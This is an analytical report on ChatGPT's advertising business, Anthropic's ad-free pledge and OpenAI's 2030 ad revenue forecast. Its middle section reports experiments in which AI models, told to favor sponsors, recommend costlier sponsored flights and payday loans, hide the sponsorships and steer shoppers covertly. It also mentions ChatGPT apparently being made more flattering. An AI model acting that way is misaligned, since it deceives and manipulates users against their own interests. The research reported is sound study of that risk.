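Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned on February 9, the day the ads test began. She explained why in a *New York Times* essay headlined "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit," according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). DT Next, an Indian newspaper, republished the essay as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

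Hitzig did not consider ads immoral, and she expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles. She worried about later versions, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules." Anthropic had made a similar argument about time, but Hitzig added the example of Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies. Facebook later dropped the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had presented as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig blamed gradual pressure from an advertising model that rewarded engagement.

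Facebook's history shows how the change can happen without anyone deciding to break a promise outright, though one example can't establish that OpenAI will do the same. The case is also relevant because Simo, who announced OpenAI's principles, had helped build Facebook's advertising.

Hitzig suspected that OpenAI's principles were already eroding. Citing press reports, she wrote that the company was optimizing for daily users, probably by making ChatGPT more flattering. If so, it started doing this before it had any ad revenue to protect. That weakens the case that ads are the source of the problem, because a company that sells subscriptions already wants people to come back, and advertising would add to that motive.

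She saw little value in Anthropic's promise as a model for OpenAI. She noted that Claude had a small fraction of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and a completely different revenue strategy. The top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all cost $200 to $250 a month, so limiting AI to people who could pay had its own dangers. She thought companies did not have to choose between running ads and excluding people who couldn't pay, and she offered three ways to avoid that choice.

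One was a cross-subsidy, in which businesses that use AI for valuable work pay a surcharge that funds free or cheap access for everyone else. Estimates of OpenAI's 2025 spending on computing for free users range from about $3 billion to $4 billion. If business customers supply around half of the company's $50 billion run rate, a surcharge of 12 to 16 percent on their bills would cover that cost, though it has probably risen since. But those customers could move to Anthropic or Google to avoid paying. Hitzig cites the US fund for affordable phone and broadband service as a precedent, but that fund works because the government requires telecom carriers to contribute. A surcharge on AI would probably need a similar law.

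Hitzig's other proposals would let companies hold and use personal data but put someone else in charge of it. Under one, a board of independent experts and users' representatives would decide which conversations OpenAI could use to target ads, and its decisions would be binding. Under the other, users would place their data with a trust or cooperative that has a legal duty to them. Hitzig cited MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may see their health records. In either case, she wanted more than "a blog post of principles." Anthropic also made its promise in a blog post, so her criticism applies to it too.

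### Who pays each company

Anthropic could give up advertising more easily than OpenAI because of who its customers are. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) describes income from subscriptions and metered use of the company's models. Around the time of the promise, PPC Land reported that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 11,900 customers were spending more than $100,000 by October 2026.

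The table compares Anthropic's figures, which Rijo took from Anthropic's filings, with OpenAI's. OpenAI's figures come from the audited documents that Zitron described, press reports and OpenAI's own announcements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized revenue, 2024 | $386 million | $3.7 billion |
| Recognized revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Most recent figure for 2026 | $17.0 billion recognized, July to September | About $50 billion annualized run rate, end of November |
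| Main sources of revenue | Metered use of models; subscriptions | Business customers, ahead of ChatGPT since August 2026 |
| Advertising | None | $1 billion annualized run rate, end of August |

The third-quarter figure comes from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Annualized, it would be $68 billion, well above OpenAI's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud providers, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share, which Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts at about 20 percent. The growth within each column is therefore more reliable than the comparison between them.

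OpenAI and Anthropic have more similar sources of income than the argument in February suggested. Both now depend mainly on businesses, and ads bring in only about 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI differs in having several hundred million users who don't pay, from whom it earns nothing unless it shows them ads.

Anthropic has a much smaller audience to offer advertisers than OpenAI does. In June 2026, MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cited an eMarketer forecast that put Claude's US reach at 5.4 percent and ChatGPT's at 36.6 percent. Nate Elliott, an analyst at eMarketer, said Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform."

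These figures give a rough estimate of what the promise costs Anthropic. Claude's reach is about 15 percent of ChatGPT's. If Anthropic earned as much from ads per person as OpenAI did at the end of August, it would take in around $150 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $185 million a day. The estimate applies a US ratio to all of OpenAI's ad revenue and ignores how many users of each product pay for it. Even if the true figure is five times higher, Anthropic gave up a few days' revenue each year and got a memorable advertising campaign in return. This doesn't make its argument wrong, but keeping the promise so far is weak evidence of how the company would behave if ads were worth a lot to it.

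Google also kept its Gemini chatbot free of ads, as PPC Land noted in February, but hardly on principle. In December 2025 it had extended ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, to 11 more countries. Google could leave ads out of Gemini because it already sold them beside AI answers in search, and because advertising revenue from search could subsidize a free chatbot.

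Anthropic's business model has its own conflicts of interest. It wrote that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer," but a company that charges for metered use earns more when its model does more work, including work the customer didn't need. Customers can limit this because they see the bill and can switch to a competitor, whereas a longer conversation with ChatGPT takes only the user's time and attention. Anthropic also told investors that its Claude Opus 5.5 model had cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, which suggests that it isn't only trying to increase billable use.

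Relying on businesses is also risky. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies were starting to question their AI bills. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40 percent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 percent. If Anthropic's corporate customers spend less, it has no advertising revenue to make up the loss. Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in the months after that report, so there was little sign of a cutback by the autumn.

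### The promise after Anthropic's stock market listing

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which requires a company to give investors a detailed account of its business and risks. Rijo found no ad-supported tier in the filing and no sign that Anthropic meant to sell ads. In the companion article on Claude's products, Rijo wrote that the filing never mentions advertising.

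If so, the filing omits the promise too. Anthropic didn't suggest to investors that it might earn ad revenue, but it also didn't tell them it had ruled ads out. Including the promise would have made it harder to drop, since investors can sue over misleading statements in such a document.

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, more than any company before it. Outside shareholders could now press it to earn more from its free users, but they would have trouble forcing it to. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of its directors,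 and the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements help management keep Claude free of ads if it wants to, but would not stop it from introducing them if it changed its mind.

The February post was still on Anthropic's website in October, with the promise and its reservation unchanged, and by early December there was no sign that the company had broken the promise. Financial pressure could still lead it to do so. Rijo reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. At ChatGPT's current ad rates, Claude's audience is far too small for ads to cover much of that spending. Anthropic would have more reason to sell ads if Claude gained a mass audience of free users, or if OpenAI showed that each free user was worth much more than about a dollar a year.

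## Experiments on ads inside chatbot conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in February about how ads would change a chatbot, but neither company supported its position with an experiment. Academic researchers have run several. The $100 billion projection depends on answers staying useful while advertisers pay and on users tolerating the ads, and the experiments bear on both.

Most of these experiments put the sponsor inside the answer, so that the chatbot itself mentions or recommends the sponsor's product. OpenAI instead sells a separate, labeled ad below the answer. Microsoft does much the same in its Copilot chatbot and adds a line explaining how the ad relates to the conversation, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). The experiments can therefore show that a chatbot will push a sponsor's product when told to, but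 not that ChatGPT does so.

### Models told to favor a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Each model received a system prompt (instructions a company gives a model before the user writes anything) that encouraged but did not order it to favor certain sponsoring airlines. A user then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at little more than half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's existing bias for or against an airline couldn't explain the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

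Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. In another experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. All the models sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and when they did, they did not mention the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. The table gives both results for four of the models, averaged across types of user and reasoning settings.

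| Model | Recommended the pricier sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship when bringing up a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Favoring a sponsor and failing to disclose the sponsorship are separate problems. Claude recommended the sponsored flight least often of these four but almost never disclosed the sponsorship, while Grok pushed sponsors hardest and was the most open about it. None of the responses the researchers checked gave false prices, flight times or stopovers. Some models, mostly older and weaker ones, left out the price.

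The worst results came from a test in which a user in financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested such a loan in at most 1 percent of trials. Every other model tested did so in more than 60 percent, including GPT-5.1 at 71 percent.

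Wu and colleagues also told models to act only in the customer's interest. This helped with many of them but mostly backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which then often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time. With those models at least, OpenAI could not have kept answers independent just by adding such an instruction. Keeping the sponsor's name from the model altogether would have been safer.

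*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time and the OpenAI models 53 percent. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 100 of their trials.

These percentages are less exact than they look, because another AI model classifies what each reply recommended. When Maier and colleagues ran the same replies from the open-weight models through three different judging models, the rate came out at 47, 65 or 71 percent. An early run gave 4.7 percent because the judging model ran out of space before it could output a verdict. The broad finding holds with all three judging models, but small differences between the models tested may not be meaningful.

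How much the sponsor paid had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations. Raising the booking site's commission from 1 to 20 percent changed them by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 made the model about 80 points more likely to recommend the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern across their models, which recommended the sponsored flight 64 percent of the time to users who seemed well off and 49 percent of the time to those who seemed poor. The recommendations seem to have depended on whether the user could afford the extra cost, which gives poorer users some protection but does little for others.

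Users who suspect a problem can protect themselves. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the user's message asking for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1 percent for the open-weight models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. The paper's title attributes the drop to the table, but the added sentence also asked for the cheapest flight. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well, with sponsored recommendations at 2.4 and 6.5 percent, respectively.

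### Shoppers and a persuasive chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow biased recommendations. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to each choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time.

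Participants also reported whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score in the table is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
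| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. The chatbot did this mostly without inventing facts. It described sponsored books at greater length and tied them to what the reader had said, while describing the others flatly or adding caveats. Talking down the alternatives was more closely linked to success than praising the sponsored book, but the researchers didn't control which tactics the chatbot used, so they can't show that those tactics caused the result.

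The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer people's choices, but not that they ended up with worse books. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so a sponsored book was as likely to be good as any other. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes the same point about this line of research, that which product a model selects does not measure how much the product benefits the buyer.

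The stakes were also low. In each group, 61 to 70 percent of participants accepted $1 in place of the book they had chosen, though the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. Salvi and colleagues note that people the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, and interpret this as real conviction. It may equally mean that few people in any group cared much about the book. Someone choosing a mortgage or a laptop would probably be harder to persuade.

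Participants got a second chance to take the dollar instead of the book after learning which books had been sponsored. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points on the search page. Most people kept their original choice, but the larger drop in the chatbot groups suggests that a chatbot loses more goodwill than a search engine when users find out it has been selling to them.

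### Whether labels help

In the book experiment, labels and a warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so the result doesn't establish that labels are useless. The comparison is also weaker than the others because the researchers ran the unlabeled version in January and the labeled one on February 9–11, just after Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials and as the first ads appeared in ChatGPT.

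The low detection score with labels is also easy to misread, because participants were asked whether the session seemed biased, and someone who had seen the "Sponsored" labels might reasonably have answered no.

An earlier experiment by Tang, Sun and colleagues gives more direct evidence on whether people see labels. They began the work after Microsoft put ads in its Bing chatbot, and released it in 2024 as *GenAI Advertising* and in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*. They built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and recruited 179 people in the US to use it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, without telling them the study was about advertising. One group saw no ads. For the other two, the chatbot worked a product into its replies wherever one was relevant, and one of these groups also saw a "Sponsored" link in the corner.

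About half the people shown the link said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked it. Between 67 and 88 percent of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. "I couldn't really tell whether it was advertising or not," one participant wrote.

People rated replies with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads. When the ads were labeled, users found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that puts sponsors inside answers therefore has a commercial reason to make its labels hard to notice. Each version of the chatbot had only about 60 users, split between two models, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Tang and colleagues also put an ad in every reply where one would fit, which is far more often than ChatGPT does.

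### Ads below the answer

These findings apply only partly to ChatGPT's ads. If OpenAI keeps ads separate from answers, as it promises, the model will have no information about sponsors when it answers, so it can't show the bias toward them that Wu and colleagues measured. None of the experiments tests whether advertising revenue could influence answers more slowly, by changing how a company trains its models. Wu and colleagues used only prompts, and they list training among the methods they didn't test.

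Their results apply more directly to commerce that OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed or allowed. A flight-booking assistant that earns commissions resembles Altman's idea of taking a cut of purchases made through ChatGPT, and Anthropic wants Claude to handle bookings too. The book experiment is also relevant to OpenAI's January mock-up, which included a button that opened a chat with an advertiser. In such a chat, the advertiser's chatbot could use all the tactics that worked on the readers.

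ChatGPT's current ads are kept out of its answers, so advertisers can't use the answers to criticize competing products. The closest match in the book experiment is the chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, although the match is inexact because those books were unlabeled and formed part of the chatbot's recommendations. That chatbot raised sponsored choices only 6.8 points above chance, compared with 41.2 points for the persuasive chatbot.

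This is reassuring for users but less encouraging for the revenue projection. In this experiment, a sponsor gained about six times as many extra customers from persuasion as from placement, and would presumably have paid more for it. Anthropic had argued that revenue targets would weaken a company's advertising rules over time. The difference between persuasion and placement gives a rough idea of how much OpenAI might gain by relaxing its own rules.

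Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested where in a chatbot's reply people prefer to see an ad. They took 258 conversations, matched an ad to each, and placed it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two versions at a time on six questions, such as which read more smoothly and which they preferred overall, giving 18,576 judgments. Half the comparisons used ads marked as sponsored, and the rest used unmarked ads.

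The researchers turned the comparisons into a score for each position, with the four scores adding up to 1. If people had no preference, every position would score 0.25. For overall preference, the results were:

| Position of the ad | Marked as sponsored | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.176 | 0.132 |
| Late in the answer | 0.252 | 0.352 |
| After the answer | 0.364 | 0.281 |

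Ignoring ties, the chance that people prefer one ad position to another is the first position's score divided by the sum of the two scores. For marked ads, people would choose an ad after the answer over one late in the answer about 59 percent of the time, since 0.364 ÷ (0.364 + 0.252) is 0.59. They would choose it over an ad before the answer about 67 percent of the time.

People also favored a labeled ad after the answer, which is OpenAI's arrangement, when asked which ad they would be more likely to click if they had to click one. OpenAI's placement therefore seems to suit both users and advertisers, at least while it labels its ads. When the ads were unmarked, people preferred them late in the answer, where they blended in.

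Ai and colleagues did not include a version without an ad, so their results can't show how much any of these ads annoyed people. Their ads were also lines of text, whereas ChatGPT's appear in visually separate boxes, and the participants weren't really shopping.

OpenAI may want to sell image and video ads as well as text ads. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 100 people imagined a version of ChatGPT with ads. They rated text, image and video ads as about equally intrusive. However, they saw the video ads as still images, and moving ads might have bothered them more.

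### What users say and what OpenAI measured

Survey results on attitudes toward ads in chatbots vary widely, partly because their questions differ. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people about ads in chatbot responses. About 65 percent called the ads unacceptable, and two people (4 percent) called them acceptable. Many worried that they would miss hidden ads because they trusted the chatbot.

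In *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, by the research firm Forrester, 83 percent of 409 users of AI chatbots and search tools said they would keep using free versions that carried ads, and 6 percent said they would switch to a paid one. People can dislike ads and still accept them in exchange for a free service, as they do with Google. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* likewise reports that free users preferred a version with ads, while existing subscribers preferred subscriptions.

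Forrester polled people in the US, UK and Canada on February 6–9, 2026, so almost none of them could have seen an ad in ChatGPT. Forrester did not weight the results to represent those countries, and people's stated plans are a poor guide to what they do. Six percent of ChatGPT's roughly 850 million free users would be about 51 million new subscribers, enough to double the number who pay. The 83 percent figure for people who said they would stay calls for similar caution, though staying takes less effort than subscribing.

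OpenAI has much better evidence because it can see how people respond to real ads, but it has published very little of it. In March, it claimed that ads had not hurt trust and that few users dismissed them, without giving figures or explaining how it measured trust or which groups of users it compared.

Fewer than 20 percent of US users on the Free and Go tiers saw an ad on a given day, so an average across everyone on those tiers could hide a loss of trust. If ads lowered trust by 5 points among the people who saw one that day, the average would fall by less than 1 point, which OpenAI could easily miss. People who strongly disliked the ads could also upgrade or opt out, leaving a more tolerant audience. Six weeks is also a short time for trust to decline. A convincing test would withhold ads from a random group of users for several months, then compare how much they trusted and used ChatGPT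 with how much other users did.

The low dismissal rate is harder to interpret. Users may not mind the ads, which would support OpenAI's plan to show many more, or they may not notice them, since an ad below the answer is easy to scroll past. OpenAI would earn nothing from unnoticed ads if advertisers pay by the click.

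## The April 2026 projection, year by year

On April 9, 2026, Axios published OpenAI's advertising revenue forecast for each year to 2030. The figures came from one unnamed source familiar with recent presentations to investors. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the story.

The Information, working from documents, reported a nearly identical forecast the same day. Its figures were about $2.4 billion for 2026, nearly $11 billion for 2027 and about $102 billion for 2030, according to Ben's Bites' *OpenAI expects ads to generate ~$2.4B in 2026 revenue*, which reprints the opening of the article. Some later commentary says that both outlets saw documents, but Axios cited only a source. That source and The Information's documents agree so closely that OpenAI very probably made this forecast. The small differences could come from rounding or from two versions of the same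 presentation.

The table shows Axios' figures, with the growth that each year requires.

| Year | Projected ad revenue | Multiple of the year before | Increase over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | – | – |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 | $8.5 billion |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 | $14 billion |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 | $28 billion |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 | $47 billion |

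### Why the early years matter most

OpenAI forecasts that its ad revenue will grow fortyfold over four years, an average of about 151 percent a year. Revenue would have to more than quadruple in 2027 and then roughly double every year through 2030, with by far the largest dollar increase in the final year.

Each year's projected revenue builds on the year before, so an early miss would carry through to 2030. If OpenAI earned $1.25 billion from ads in 2026, half its target, and then matched every growth multiple in the table, it would earn $50 billion in 2030. To reach $100 billion from that start, it would have to almost triple its ad revenue every year for four years. If it met its 2026 target but grew ad revenue 2.3-fold in 2027 instead of 4.4-fold, then matched the later multiples, it would earn about $52 billion in 2030. If it hit every target a year late, it would earn $53 billion in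 2030, the amount projected for 2029.

This arithmetic holds the later growth rates fixed, but they could change, and the effect of a miss depends on its cause. If OpenAI missed a target because it was slow to open ads to new countries, it could catch up once it opened them there. Growth would probably disappoint in later years too if the cause was that advertisers tried the ads and then stopped paying for them.

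The $11 billion projected for 2027 is demanding even after a good end to 2026, since it requires an average of about $917 million a month. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), Friar put the annual advertising run rate at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, or $250 million a month. The average month of 2027 would have to bring in more than three and a half times that holiday peak.

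OpenAI raised its forecast mainly for the later years. In September 2025 it expected free users and some other new products to bring in $10 billion in 2027 and $60 billion in 2030. The April figures, which cover ads alone, are 10 percent higher for 2027 and two-thirds higher for 2030. Two months of test ads had given OpenAI very little evidence to justify so much more confidence about 2030.

### The assumption about revenue per user

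The Information reported an assumption about ad revenue per user in addition to the assumption of 2.75 billion weekly users. OpenAI expected to average $3.50 per user in 2026, $12 in 2027 and nearly $60 in 2030, according to *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030* (Drecksler, 2026).

The assumptions of 2.75 billion weekly users and $60 in revenue per user don't fit together if both refer to the same users. At $60 each, 2.75 billion people would bring in $165 billion. The projected $100 billion is only about $36 for each of them. Dividing The Information's revenue figures by its revenue per user gives about 690 million people in 2026, 920 million in 2027 and 1.7 billion in 2030. OpenAI may have left out subscribers who see no ads, or people in countries where it doesn't sell them, but its definition of a user isn't public.

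In The Information's figures, the number of users grows about 2.5-fold between 2026 and 2030, while revenue per user grows about 17-fold. Most of OpenAI's ad revenue growth would therefore have to come from showing each user more ads or charging advertisers more for them.

*How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?*, an analysis on the mobile advertising site Mobile Dev Memo, reaches the same conclusion. It gives 151 percent as the required annual growth in revenue per user, but that is the rate for total ad revenue. Revenue per user would have to grow about 103 percent a year, roughly doubling each year, to go from $3.50 to $60 in four years. That $60 would be close to the $57.03 per user that the article gives for Meta in 2025, though the two companies may count users differently.

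According to the same article, extending the spring test to every free user in the world would, by itself, have earned OpenAI just over $1 billion a year, about 1 percent of the 2030 figure. That was a rough calculation, and the article called it doubtful that advertisers would keep paying a CPM of $60 once there was so much more ad space to buy.

### What ads are meant to pay for

In February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors to expect total revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, according to *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). It planned to spend about $600 billion on computing infrastructure by then. Its earlier figure of $1.4 trillion covered a longer period, so OpenAI had not necessarily cut its planned spending by more than half.

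The Information puts projected total revenue for 2030 at $284 billion, up from $13 billion in 2025. Ads would supply 36 percent of it. The other $182 billion would have to come from subscriptions, business customers and anything else OpenAI sells. That is about 14 times the company's total 2025 revenue, so the projection assumes very steep growth outside advertising too.

The $100 billion was probably part of the total from the start, so Axios' April story did not mean that OpenAI had become more optimistic. Earlier in the year, The Information reported that OpenAI had raised its five-year revenue forecast by about 27 percent, and listed advertising and hardware among the newer businesses included. OpenAI also expected to burn more than twice as much cash through 2030 as it had predicted before. The Information put the cost of training and running its AI over that period at $665 billion,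 somewhat more than Ghaffary's figure.

Axios' yearly figures add up to $191.5 billion, a little under a third of the $600 billion, but about four-fifths of that revenue would arrive in 2029 and 2030. Ads would have brought in $38.5 billion by the end of 2028, while OpenAI forecast in early 2026 that it would burn $85 billion in cash in 2028 alone. Investors and lenders therefore have to pay for most of the computing power while OpenAI is building it up, and the ad revenue forecast for the end of the decade gives them a reason to do so.

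STEEPWORKS's *OpenAI Forecasts Advertising to Hit $102 billion by 2030*, a short summary of The Information's article, says that OpenAI expected ads to become its largest source of revenue by the end of the decade. The summary misdates the first two forecasts, so it deserves some caution. At 36 percent of total revenue, ads could be the largest source only if the rest came from several smaller ones. But revenue from business customers has since overtaken consumer revenue, sooner than OpenAI had planned, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* (2026).

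### Why show investors a figure for 2030?

OpenAI's present revenue can't justify the price of its shares, so whether an investor finds the price reasonable depends mostly on whether they believe the company's revenue forecast. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave the company's valuation in June 2026 as $852 billion. That is about 65 times its 2025 revenue, but only three times the revenue it forecast for 2030, or nearly five times if ad revenue is excluded from the forecast.

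Axios offered a similar explanation, that OpenAI wanted to convince investors, including potential buyers in an initial public offering (IPO), that it had several sources of revenue that could grow along with its computing costs. On June 8 the company said it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the kind of filing that Anthropic published in October. It announced this because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). OpenAI now expects to list in 2027.

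A forecast for private investors carries less authority than the figures a listed company publishes. Auditors check what a company has earned but don't vouch for its predictions. Many listed companies also publish forecasts, known as guidance, but usually only for the next quarter or year. All investors receive this guidance at the same time and can soon compare it with the results. OpenAI showed its forecast to selected investors, and the public learned of it through leaks.

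The leaks also omit important accounting definitions. In 2025 OpenAI was considering shopping commissions as well as ads, and neither report makes clear whether the $100 billion includes them. Forlini notes that leaked figures from AI startups often use non-standard measures instead of ordinary accounting rules.

OpenAI's S-1 might not mention the $100 billion. US law gives listed companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but the protection doesn't cover IPOs, so companies rarely include long-range forecasts in an S-1. They do have to include audited revenue for past years. If OpenAI reports advertising separately, outsiders will have their first audited number to compare with the $2.5 billion.

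### OpenAI's case and the first replies

OpenAI argues that its audience is unusually large and unusually close to making decisions. It wrote in its August 31 post that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT every week and that people come to it "with clear goals," such as choosing software for a business or planning a renovation. *OpenAI's ambitious (and unrealistic?) advertising targets*, an April newsletter article from Cafetech in English, explains how this might lead to revenue. People who are close to buying something should be more likely to buy after seeing an ad, and if enough of them use ChatGPT, advertisers can't ignore it.

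That is a good reason to expect a large advertising business, but not to expect $100 billion rather than, say, $20 billion. The size depends on how many conversations involve something to sell and what advertisers will keep paying, and OpenAI has published neither figure.

Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, wrote on the day of the reports that OpenAI should stop giving investors long-range revenue forecasts, and asked how anyone could take one for 2030 seriously. He noted that Jim Chanos, an analyst and well-known skeptic, had suggested in February that the company's projections were maybe "just guesses." Peers found the 2026 figure ambitious for a company that had started testing ads only in February, and the later figures more so. His main objection, that the forecast reaches too far ahead, would apply to almost any young company's five-year projections. It is a reason to put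 little weight on the $100 billion figure, but it doesn't show that actual revenue will be lower.

The newsletter article raised more specific problems. OpenAI had only begun to test a self-service system, which it would need to reach the millions of small businesses that buy ads from Google and Meta. Some advertisers also reported that fewer than 1 percent of the ads they paid for led to a click. At a CPM of $60, they were paying more than $6 a click, above the $3 to $5 that OpenAI later suggested as a starting bid.

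In *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year*, the research firm eMarketer worried more about trust. It cited an Ipsos poll in which 63 percent of consumers agreed that ads reduced their trust in AI outputs and 24 percent disagreed. The poll measured attitudes and is weak evidence of how many people would leave. eMarketer also wrote that the projection would put OpenAI on a par with Google by 2030, which is mistaken. Google's advertising brought in $294.69 billion in 2025, by Sophia's figures, and Meta's $196.18 billion.

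Mobile Dev Memo was the most sympathetic of these early critics, calling the challenge "formidable" but "surmountable." It credited OpenAI with employing many people who had worked on Meta's ads. But it said it would become skeptical if, within six to twelve months, OpenAI had not learned to target ads to likely buyers and greatly improved its measurement of results. OpenAI has since introduced campaigns aimed at conversions. The article also warned that showing more ads could drive users away, so that pursuing one of OpenAI's assumptions would make it miss the other.

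### The forecast since April

OpenAI had not publicly confirmed, revised or withdrawn the figures by early December 2026. Its August post described advertising as "one pillar" of the business but gave no target for any later year.

Outside estimates have disagreed widely. In July, MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026) reported that the last of a series of scenarios for OpenAI's ads from New Street Research, an investment research firm, passed $100 billion. MediaPost called that scenario "remarkably bullish." eMarketer estimated that OpenAI's US ad revenue would fall 90 percent short of the five-year target, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI's ad strategy faces a major reality check*. Because that estimate excludes other countries, it can't show that OpenAI will miss a worldwide target by close to 90 percent.

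The rest of OpenAI's plan has come under more strain than the ads. Its total run rate at the end of November was about 20 percent below internal expectations, Forlini reported, and the company expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, up from the $25 billion it had forecast early in the year. Its computing commitments through the end of the decade had reached about $750 billion, according to Park (2026), of the Korean news site inews24. If OpenAI's other businesses also fell 20 percent short in 2030 while ads met their target, ads would make up about 41 percent of its revenue instead of 36 percent.

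According to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a December 3 memo that near-term revenue was now the company's "north star." He called weekly users a proxy that still needs "a second step to turn into revenue." He told staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it. He also told them to plan for six months ahead because "two years is an eternity in AI," and by that standard even OpenAI has little reason to trust a forecast for 2030.

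The memo is also in some tension with OpenAI's January promise to put users' trust ahead of revenue. Anthropic and Hitzig had predicted this sort of pressure, although Brockman's instructions applied to the whole company and, as reported, did not change the rules for ads.

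## The assumption of 2.75 billion weekly users

OpenAI's advertising forecast depends on having many more weekly users, though Brockman may regard that number as only a proxy. ChatGPT had a little over 900 million weekly users when Axios reported the projection in April 2026, about a third of the 2.75 billion that OpenAI expects its products to reach by 2030. Constantin reported that ChatGPT has since reached 1.2 billion and that OpenAI still plans to add more.

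### From launch to 1.2 billion

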